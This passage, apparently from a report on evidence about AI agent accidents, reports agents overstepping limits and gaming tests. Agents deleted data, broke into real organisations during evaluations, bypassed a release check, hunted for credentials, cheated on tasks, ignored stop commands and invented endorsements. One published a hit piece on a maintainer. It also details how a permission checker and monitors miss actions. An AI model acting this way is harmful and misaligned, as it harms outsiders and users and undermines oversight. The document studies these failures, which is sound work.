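A third response is to match the conclusion to the evidence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish evidence of what a model does, what harm follows and why it happens. They count informal reports as evidence of behaviour, and say such evidence can be enough to justify monitoring, further investigation or a public warning. Claims about a model's intentions require experiments that rule out other explanations. They answer the objection that waiting for proof could be disastrous by saying that people may act on uncertain evidence as long as they describe it as uncertain.

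This seems the right standard for accidents at home. Summerfield and colleagues' complaint that laboratory scenarios often push a model towards bad behaviour does not apply to Yue's case, because she was only trying to tidy her email. The point about anecdotes applies more strongly to such accidents, because researchers in a laboratory can repeat a scenario and count how often the behaviour occurs.

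### Safety researchers as witnesses

Safety researchers should be better than most people at reporting an accident. They know that a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, they can usually find the logs, and they can recognise a failure that another user might dismiss as a glitch. But they can still get the diagnosis wrong, and Shlegeris's account left out a likely cause that was visible in his transcript.

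Experts also disagree about the same material. When two of them scored 52 posts for Shaffer Shane and colleagues, their agreement was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is respectable, but one expert may still see "scheming" where another sees a software fault.

The researcher's own expectations are a more serious problem. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that researchers who worry about dangerous AI may over-interpret odd behaviour as "rogue", especially in a close-knit community whose members share the worry. Expectations can also distort a reassuring result. In 1892 the hygienist Max von Pettenkofer drank cholera bacteria, became only mildly ill and kept his mistaken theory of the disease. Expectations can even affect the event itself. Shlegeris let his agent continue partly because he was amused, and someone uninterested in how agents fail might have stopped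 it.

Safety researchers can have professional reasons both to report a failure and to keep quiet about it. A dramatic failure supports the case for their work and may attract attention to it, but it can also embarrass them, as it did Yue. She had little to gain from blaming herself, which makes her admission more credible but doesn't make her theory about compaction any more likely to be true. Researchers employed by AI companies may also care how their employer's products, or a competitor's, appear.

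Uneven public attention probably distorts the overall picture most. A safety director who loses control of an agent makes a better story than an accountant who does, so far more people hear about her accident. Safety researchers may also use agents differently from most people, either taking more care or giving them more freedom to see what happens, so even a complete record of their accidents would not show how often agents fail for everyone else.

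## Experiments that reached people who had not agreed to take part

Shlegeris and Yue suffered the consequences of their own accidents. An agent that can send email, post on websites or submit code can also harm strangers, even if it runs on a separate machine. A sandbox with an open internet connection protects the operator's files but does little to protect anyone the agent can write to.

### AI Village

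The best-documented case is AI Village, a public experiment that the nonprofit Sage has run since 1 April 2025. The agents use computers and accounts that Sage set up for them, so it isn't an informal self-experiment. But as in many such experiments, people give agents an open-ended goal, mostly leave them alone and publish what happens.

Each agent in the AI Village has its own Linux computer, a Google account with Gmail and a GitHub account, according to *How the AI Village works* by Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator. Staff usually post a new goal in the agents' group chat on Mondays and send one to four more messages during the week. The project began with four agents running for two hours a day and later grew to 27 running for eight hours a day, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. A forum post, *My pitch for the AI Village*,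 argues that the public and scientists probably benefit from seeing what agents can do and how they tend to behave, though it concedes that the project could add to the hype about AI.

Over two weeks in autumn 2025, four Claude models in the Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities, other non-governmental organisations and games journalists. Tekofsky examined the emails for the project and reported in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that most contained errors or invented claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. This mistake was the intended recipients' main protection, and later agents were unlikely to keep making it. An earlier version of the article said that the agents had "sent" about 300 emails, and that wording still circulates.

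The agents sent some of the emails while working toward a goal of reducing global poverty. They had built a web tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and they asked charities to adopt it. Only Heifer International answered, and two of its representatives separately declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents about the refusal but also claimed that Heifer had "validated" the tool. The claim grew over dozens of emails, until the agents were telling other charities that Heifer was deploying the tool worldwide. Claude Opus 4.1's memory file contained both the refusal and the claim of validation.

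The rest promoted a puzzle game, with invented teacher testimonials and user numbers. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the models' reasoning. Intent matters for judging the models, but a charity that received a false endorsement was misinformed either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails in the same set-up, all truthful.

### The email to Rob Pike

On 22 December 2025, Binksmith gave the Village's ten agents a holiday goal of doing as many "random acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

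AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own account of the week, has a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. On the first day, Claude Haiku sent 24 thank-you emails and Claude Opus sent 11. The agents counted a total of 118 acts by Christmas Eve and 157 by Christmas Day. They treated an email as complete once it appeared in the Sent folder, a check they called "Law M". The summary mentions only one confirmed positive response, from a woman with a chair-caning business, so the score under Binksmith's rule was much closer to one than to 157.

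Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's public logs to trace one of these emails. Its recipient, Rob Pike, co-created the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8. The times are in UTC on 25 December:

- At 18:37 Claude Opus 4.5 reported that it had found Pike's address and typed it into a new message. The address came from the technical record of a code change on GitHub, which can show an author's email address even when their profile hides it.
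- At 18:39 it had added a subject line.
- At 18:42 it had typed six paragraphs about Pike's career.
- At 18:43 it had sent the message and checked that the Sent folder had gone from 58 emails to 59. It then began choosing the next recipient.

The agent's computer session ended three times before the email was finished, and each time the agent started a new one. No person read the email before the agent sent it. It was the agent's third email that day, after ones to the language designers Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum. Its list of candidates for the fourth included Linus Torvalds and Brendan Eich, whom Claude Haiku had emailed the day before.

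About four hours later, Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky and wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. He was angry about the AI industry's spending and environmental damage as well as the message. Van Rossum replied to the agent, "Stop." The developer Dan Abramov told it to inform the whole Village that spamming people is not a kindness.

AI Digest dates these two complaints to 18:10 on Christmas Day, but they probably came to light on 26 December. The agent's own list shows that it didn't write to van Rossum until 18:28 on Christmas Day. One agent also commented that the complaints supported "Adam's new policy", which Binksmith set out on the 26th. The logs therefore don't show that the agent read an accusation of spamming and still emailed Pike half an hour later.

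### Willison's objection and the new rules

Willison found the project interesting as a test of the models, but he objected to it wasting the time of people who had nothing to do with it. He thought Tekofsky's article missed the point by focusing on errors in the emails, because a person should review even an accurate email before it goes to a stranger. He also criticised the project for signing messages with a model's name, which led some people to blame Anthropic for an experiment it had no part in.

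Binksmith replied that the project wants to know how well agents can do real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, and that the agents need real accounts for this. He wrote that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the team had not yet decided how to handle it. He accepted that the team should probably have changed the instructions when the agents began writing to organisations about poverty. He thought the emails had probably wasted very little time, but he had now told the agents to stop because people had reacted more negatively than the team predicted. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* quotes him as saying that observing how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important".

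Binksmith is right that researchers can't learn how agents organise an event unless the agents have some contact with people, but those people can be volunteers. Larissa Schiavo, in *PRIMARY HOPE*, describes offering to help the Village's agents in June 2025. The kindness experiment needed even less contact. Staff could have held every outgoing email in a queue and lost only the replies. They would still have seen in the logs that Claude Opus looked up Pike's address and wrote to him without asking whether he would want the email.

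Limiting the agents was awkward. On 26 December staff told them not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead, and 37 minutes later Binksmith ruled out unsolicited contributions and comments on GitHub too. Willison had at first wondered why the team didn't disable the email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register for free webmail elsewhere.

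Agents in the Village must now submit the recipient and text of a message to staff before they contact a person or post on a website meant for people. Staff approve the message only if it should provide "substantial value" to the recipient. Agents can still reply freely to anyone who writes to them. Binksmith says the team introduced the rule because agents often overestimated the value of their messages or didn't consider it at all. The rule appears to rely partly on agents following instructions, since staff tell them to use the approval tool and not to proceed after a refusal, and Binksmith does not describe any technical block.

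Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) points out that Pike had himself helped to release a text generator on unsuspecting readers four decades earlier. He designed the program, Mark V. Shaney, with Bruce Ellis, using code by Don Mitchell. It took two consecutive words, randomly picked a word that had followed them in a sample text, and repeated the process. It posted the results to a singles group on Usenet, an early network of discussion boards, and many readers took it for a person.

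Those readers hadn't agreed to take part either, and the posts had no label like the one on Pike's email. But a post on a public board is easier to ignore than a personal message, and Mark V. Shaney could not look up anyone's address. A single program of this kind was also a novelty then. The writer Robin Sloan complains that AI-written messages full of tailored praise now make it harder for sincere people to get their emails read.

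### Two cases from outside safety research

Nothing suggests that the operators in the next two cases work in AI safety. Both set up agents as experiments and gave them a good deal of freedom.

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the submission. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. The post, about 1,100 words long, accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping".

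In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh worried that an employer's AI system might one day find the agent's post and treat it as true. He spent hours that day writing a public response. When the news site Ars Technica covered the story, it attributed quotations to him that an AI tool had made up. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported that Ars Technica withdrew the piece.

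The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator calls the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts to keep it from leaking the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did.

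The operator supervised the agent very little. When it reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator's statement does include the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but "did" is apparently a slip for "did not", since the rest of the statement says the opposite. After the criticism began, the operator told the agent to be more professional. The operator kept it running for six days after the post appeared.

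The agent's instruction file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down". The operator may not have written every line, because OpenClaw agents can edit this file and the operator did not know when some of the lines appeared. Shambaugh found that the agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. Full logs from the operator's machine could probably settle the question, but the operator has not published them. The operator is responsible either way, because they told the agent to deal with people's objections by itself.

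In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails whose senders describe themselves as autonomous agents. One sender, "Tenner", says that an operator gave it a server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to increase the balance to $10. Tenner says its rules prohibited it from using the operator's identity, from forging documents or defeating identity checks, and from claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked.

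The agent's rules did not limit whom it could contact. It set up its own mail server, and the recipients' servers accepted six of its seven messages. Captchas and limits on new accounts kept it off many websites, and one forum deleted its post because the account was less than a week old. The email contains a complaint that such barriers block openly declared bots just as they block hidden ones. But the barriers also give the people who run the websites a way to refuse both kinds.

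The other email reports a survey of 477 servers in the discussion network Lemmy. Eight had sign-up forms with instructions designed to catch language models. The sender says it did not apply to join any of them.

A reader asked how autonomous these agents were. Schneier accepted that people might be behind the emails, although he thought both read like AI writing. Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario* reports that other researchers have received emails from agents inviting them to discuss consciousness. The emails seem to have inconvenienced Schneier only slightly, and they gave him material for a blog post, but someone less interested in the subject would have been interrupted for no benefit.

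### Formal tests that reached outsiders

Professional testers have also affected people who never agreed to take part, sometimes more seriously than any of these experiments. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of how well models can attack computer systems. The testers deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the model developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

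In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases. Willison wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies".

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. AI Village made a similar mistake with email. In the autumn, its agents invented most of the addresses they used. By December, an agent could find a real address that its owner had not displayed, but the access rules had changed little.

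Anthropic's models reached the internet by accident while the company was testing them on simulated break-ins built by an outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that three models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January.

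One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it recognised that the target was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

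Formal procedures therefore did not reliably protect outsiders. The professional cases differ from the others mainly in how people discovered the problem and what happened afterwards.

| Case | Who noticed | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Village emails | Recipients | The agents' logs |
| Attack on Shambaugh | Shambaugh | GitHub activity and an anonymous statement |
| Email from "Tenner" | Schneier | The email and the agent's own ledger |
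| AISI test | AISI's security team | A technical report with the exact prompt |
| Anthropic tests | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts | Two reports and one full transcript |

AISI's security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. They reviewed every run, informed GitHub and other affected parties, and arranged to discuss an outside review with the evaluation organisation METR. Anthropic took much longer to notice, and began searching its records only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It did not find the January case until August. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not known about the intrusions.

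Anthropic was also able to correct its account because it had good records. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Its researchers then altered the evidence at points in the transcripts and reran models from there. By September they had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. They also wrote that they should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

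These accounts still come from the organisations responsible, though Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. AI Village was more open than either institution in one respect, since Willison could reconstruct the Pike email within about a day without asking anyone's permission. Shambaugh had to investigate the attack on himself with help from volunteers.

### Consent, notice and review

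A reader of Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), which discusses AISI's report, asked what gives such organisations the right to attack outsiders. They have no right to break into a system without its owner's permission. Other harms are less clear-cut, and safeguards against one may do little against another.

Consent is hard to get from strangers because the request is itself an unsolicited message. Recruiting volunteers avoids this problem. After the complaints, AI Village's own agents designed a website where people could ask for help. Telling recipients that a message comes from an AI system does little to avoid wasting their time. The email Pike received was clearly labelled, but it had already interrupted him by the time he read the label.

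People can refuse in advance. Scientific Python, which offers guidance to open-source developers, suggests a policy under which "Autonomous agents may not contribute". Such policies only work if operators look for them and follow them.

The most practical safeguard is for the operator to review an agent's messages before they are sent. Reading the 157 Christmas messages at two minutes each would have taken AI Village's staff about five hours. Review also puts the work on the people who chose to run the experiment. But it depends on the reviewer's judgement. Binksmith's team was surprised by how badly people reacted, so a reviewer from that team might well have approved the email to Pike.

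False statements can harm the people they describe as well as the people who read them. Even if a charity had agreed to receive test emails, it could not have consented on behalf of Heifer, whose name the agents were misusing. Review can work well here if the reviewer checks the facts. Heifer's refusals were in the agents' own inboxes, where a reviewer could have found them. If MJ Rathbun's operator had been required to approve the attack on Shambaugh, either the attack would not have been published or the operator would have been clearly responsible for it.

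Telling people that they are dealing with an agent also has some value. Shambaugh already knew that an agent had written the accusation, so he did not fear that an obsessive person might come after him. But someone who later finds only the accusation may not know that an agent wrote it.

AI Village warns in its emails that it publishes conversations with its agents online by default, so even a reply that only objects is published, as van Rossum's was. The logs also contained recipients' email addresses, which Willison removed from his write-up. The project could ask people for consent before publishing their replies, or remove their names and addresses if they don't answer. This matters more now that the project offers researchers over a year of transcripts. Asking for consent wouldn't have helped the people whose data was in the database that Anthropic's model reached, because they had no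 dealings with Anthropic. They could only be told afterwards, probably by the company that held their data.

**Intrusion.** A tester can get permission from the owner of a chosen target, but not from everyone an agent might find on the internet. Testers need to tell victims afterwards, because they may not have noticed the intrusion, but telling them does not make it acceptable. A person also can't easily approve each step, as the runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

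Anthropic found that its new automatic live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. Another type of automatic monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Review is most useful before the run starts, when someone can ask whether the agent needs the internet. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

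Anthropic considers these intrusions unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. A researcher trying out an email assistant at home therefore has more reason to worry about bothering strangers, misinforming them or exposing their messages than about an intrusion.

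## How often agents go wrong: usage records, incident collections and controlled tests

Anthropic's view that break-ins are unlikely in ordinary use is a claim about a rate, which nobody can check with one laptop. Larger bodies of evidence come from AI companies that keep records of how people use their agents, several groups that collect accidents users make public, and testers who give agents the same tasks many times and count the failures. Their figures measure different things, and none directly measures the chance that an agent with access to someone's email will damage it.

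### Usage records

Anthropic has enough data to measure rare failures. One of its studies of how people use Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A failure that happened in one session in 10,000 would turn up about 40 times, enough to estimate the true rate at between roughly 0.7 and 1.4 per 10,000. By the rule of three, a researcher working alone would need 30,000 sessions without a failure to show that the rate was probably no higher than one in 10,000.

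Anthropic's publications from such records mostly concern how people supervise agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a gradual shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

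A person can step in only while watching the agent, and Shlegeris was away from his for about ten minutes. Half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

Interruptions are a poor measure of failure, because people interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases, they had enough help to continue by themselves.

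The same study examined 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which lets other people's software use its models. Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% as having some human involvement. Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper limit because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

The 0.8% figure counts irreversible actions, whether or not they were mistakes. Operators presumably wanted most of these roughly 8,000 actions. The figure leaves out harmful actions that could be undone. Trashed emails can usually be recovered, so an accident like Yue's could add hundreds of unwanted deletions to the "reversible" total. The share of tasks with at least one irreversible action must be higher than 0.8%, since a single task can involve dozens of calls.

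These records are weakest for personal agents like the one Yue used. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, but it cannot reliably join separate API requests from other people's software into sessions. It can see the text that accompanied a particular tool call, but if compaction had already removed a rule such as "wait for my approval" from that text, a forbidden deletion could look authorised.

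### Permission prompts and the automatic checker

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so users would accept most prompts whether or not they read them carefully. The share of dangerous proposals that users accept would be a better test of their attention, but Anthropic's account does not include it. The remaining 7% is not a failure rate for the agent, since users may refuse a safe action because they changed their minds.

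Anthropic also keeps an internal log of unwanted actions by agents. Its published examples come from everyday work and resemble Shlegeris's accident more than they resemble a laboratory test:

- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of some code. The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local copies.
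- A user said "cancel my job". The agent picked the job on a shared cluster with the most similar name and tried to delete it.
- An agent that couldn't log in to a service began searching configuration files for other credentials.
- A safety check blocked a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

Anthropic attributes such cases to "overeager" agents, which try to help but go further than the user intended. The log might be enough to estimate a failure rate if Anthropic published the number of entries and the number of sessions they came from. The published account includes neither, so the examples show that such failures happen but not how often. They are still useful because they come from a company's own records and not from social media.

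#### How well the checker works

Figures are available for auto mode, the setting in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the checker to approve something it shouldn't, and removes the results of tool calls to keep out prompt injections. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass re-examines what was flagged.

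Anthropic tested the checker on three sets of actions:

| Actions | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic staff's agents | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless actions wrongly blocked |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Invented attempts to steal data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second pass reduced this to 0.4%, or about 40 of the 10,000, but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

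Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, which is too few for a precise estimate. The simplest formula for a 95% interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 7% to 28%. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, gives roughly 9% to 30%. Even this is approximate, because Anthropic may have averaged several runs: the first-pass figure of 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions out of 52.

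The interval also doesn't reflect how Anthropic found the 52 actions. In each case, an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the checker might do worse on those if what made people miss them also makes a model miss them.

The 17% is the share of overeager actions that the checker misses, not the rate at which agents attempt them. If agents attempted one such action in every 1,000 sessions, the checker would let one through about every 5,900 sessions. If they attempted one in every ten sessions, it would let one through about every 59. The danger to the user is a hundred times greater in the second case, even though the checker's miss rate is the same.

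In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but accepted too little evidence that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Yue's instructions were much clearer. A checker would have had good grounds to block the deletions, provided that the harness kept her instruction "don't action until I tell you to" available to it after compaction.

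Anthropic considers auto mode much better for people who would otherwise turn off permission prompts, but arguably worse for those who read every prompt carefully. The autonomy study suggests that the first group is large.

### Incident collections

Incident collections contain many more cases than any one person can report, but they still don't include the total number of times agents were used, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. The conclusions they can support also depend heavily on how accidents come to be included.

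The AI Incident Database normally requires a report published elsewhere. Yue's accident qualified because Business Insider covered it, and the database added an entry on 18 June 2026, almost four months after the accident. The OECD's incident monitor is faster because it collects and classifies news stories automatically.

Both therefore depend on what journalists choose to cover. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that this favours incidents that are new, emotional or clearly harmful over technical ones. An agent that deletes a stranger's test files is unlikely to make the news. Counting entries can also mislead because one entry can cover many incidents. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry for Shaffer Shane and colleagues' whole study of nearly 700 cases. A rise in entries is fairly good evidence that the press is paying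 more attention to AI failures, but much weaker evidence that agents fail more often.

#### Searching social media directly

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected posts from X to avoid relying on press reports. They began with 3.39 million posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of these. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining 183,420 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour, on a scale up to 9. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

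The total depends heavily on the scoring threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. That score is for cases where scheming or something like it is more plausible than an ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the report's credibility is in some doubt. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents. Only one incident, MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh, scored 8, and none scored 9.

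The researchers also checked whether the nearly fivefold rise in monthly incidents, from 65 to 319, was only due to more people complaining about AI. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and posts expressing any negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold, so more complaining is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Growth in the number of users could explain much of the trend, though. Anthropic says Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The trend is still useful for estimating how many people need help with such accidents, because that depends on the total number of failures.

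#### Accidents that programmers report

A second collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 unverified user reports. They come from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, so programmers are probably heavily over-represented. A language model assigned each report to one or more categories.

Overeagerness accounts for 43.4% of the reports, destructive actions for 17.2% and unauthorised access for 6.6%. Unauthorised communication, the category closest to the unwanted emails from AI Village, accounts for 2.0%. Harm was rated negligible or minor in 78.8% of cases and severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 121 cases (3.4%).

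These percentages are shares of complaints. People probably report a deleted database more readily than a needless extra file, so destructive actions may make up less than 17.2% of all failures. Quiet failures such as a leaked password could be underrepresented, because users may never discover them.

#### Incidents that companies disclose

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller and more selective. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own tests and took 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the public cases, three come from OpenAI and 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models.

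METR's collection has seven times as many incidents from Anthropic as from OpenAI because Anthropic had described more incidents in enough detail for METR to include them. This does not mean that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often. Ranking companies by published incidents would penalise the most open ones, and the same applies to researchers who report their own accidents.

METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, because no agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase its logs. This is reassuring for a company with a monitoring team, but less so for someone running an agent at home, who may have complete logs but not read them until after the damage is done.

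### Controlled tests

Testers know how many runs they made, so they can calculate how often agents go wrong. Most of the recent rates are for *reward hacking*, in which an agent passes the checks on a task by taking a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat in this way on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models, and each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

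Cheating rates vary widely between models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. An accident with one model is therefore poor evidence about another, even when both run in the same harness. The four open-weight models cheated in between 16.6% and 44.1% of runs, so researchers who choose such a model to let others repeat their experiment may end up with one that cheats more.

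Small differences between scores mean less, because each variant of a scenario ran only five times and the interval for Opus 5.5 extends from 1.2% to 7.8%. Averaging also hides how failures are distributed. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model would be safe for most users but very unsafe for a few.

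Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scoring software, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without telling anyone. This is close to what happened to Yue, but the average score also covers behaviour that would not harm anyone's files. Gray Swan publishes results for each test environment, so readers worried about deletions don't have to rely on the average.

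A low cheating score also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in other ways. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to prompt injection in Gray Swan's test, but they cheated more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone choosing a model for an email assistant might care more about prompt injection, because strangers can write to the inbox.

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which could give it a reason to treat them gently. It says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

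#### How the instructions and the judge affect the rate

AISI has measured cheating in tests of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It counted any run in which the agent went outside the scope of its task or broke the rules. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, the highest rate of the five models, according to *最新安全评估报告* by the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026). Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%. The agents searched the internet for published answers, attacked systems that were not their targets and looked for answers leaking from the test software.

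GPT-5.4's cheating rate comes from 475 runs, so its interval from sampling error alone is about 11% to 18%. AISI says the true rates may be higher, because the language model it used to find cheating may have missed some cases.

Instructions can greatly change how often agents cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under these instructions, and some agents switched from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure.

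Four models appeared to cheat more under stricter instructions. However, the study's 1,518 runs work out to one for each combination of model, task and instructions, so each model had only 23 runs under a given set of instructions. With so few runs, a couple of extra violations could be chance.

The amount of cheating found also depends on how hard people look for it. Kouremetis contrasts these results with an earlier review by NIST, the US standards agency, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a set of hacking tasks called Cybench. NIST describes its figures as what its review tool detected and warns against treating them as absolute rates.

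One way to avoid relying on unreliable judges is to design tests with violations that software can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to terminal tasks and uses software to detect when an agent takes one, so neither a person nor a language model has to decide what counts as cheating.

Researchers could rerun Yue's accident the same way, using an invented mailbox. Software could record every deletion and count any made before approval as a failure. A cheating score can't replace this test, because an agent that never looks for shortcuts may still lose an instruction.

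The rates from these tests don't transfer directly to a home computer either. Testers often choose tasks that offer a tempting shortcut, but many ordinary requests, such as finding an invoice, offer none. A personal inbox also contains oddities that a designed scenario leaves out. Depending on the task, the rate at home could be much lower than the test result, or higher.

### Comparison with the first-person reports

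The best-supported failure is agents doing more than their users intended. Shlegeris's agent did this when it upgraded his desktop, and there are other cases in Anthropic's log, users' complaints and the tests. The evidence is similar for agents deleting things without permission, such as the branches in Anthropic's log and the shared file in Gray Swan's scenario. Neither failure is limited to safety researchers or amateur set-ups.

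The incident collections add less independent support than their size suggests, because they consist largely of first-person reports. Yue's accident, for example, is in the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and Shaffer Shane and colleagues' collection, but all three entries trace back to the same posts. Anthropic's log and the controlled tests are better corroboration because they record different events.

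The evidence that agents continue after being told to stop is more mixed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found at least one other agent that reportedly ignored repeated stop commands. It signed up for an email service in its user's name when it was supposed to be retrieving a verification code. Google DeepMind's shutdown tests offer only partial support, because the model tested certainly received the notice, while Yue's agent may not have received her messages. Anthropic counts how often people interrupt Claude Code, not how often the agent keeps going afterwards.

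The evidence that compaction can remove a safety instruction comes almost entirely from Yue and other individual users. The figures from Anthropic, AISI and Gray Swan's cheating test don't measure this failure. It is plausible and its mechanism is known, but there is no good estimate of how often it happens, so it would be particularly useful for researchers to reproduce.

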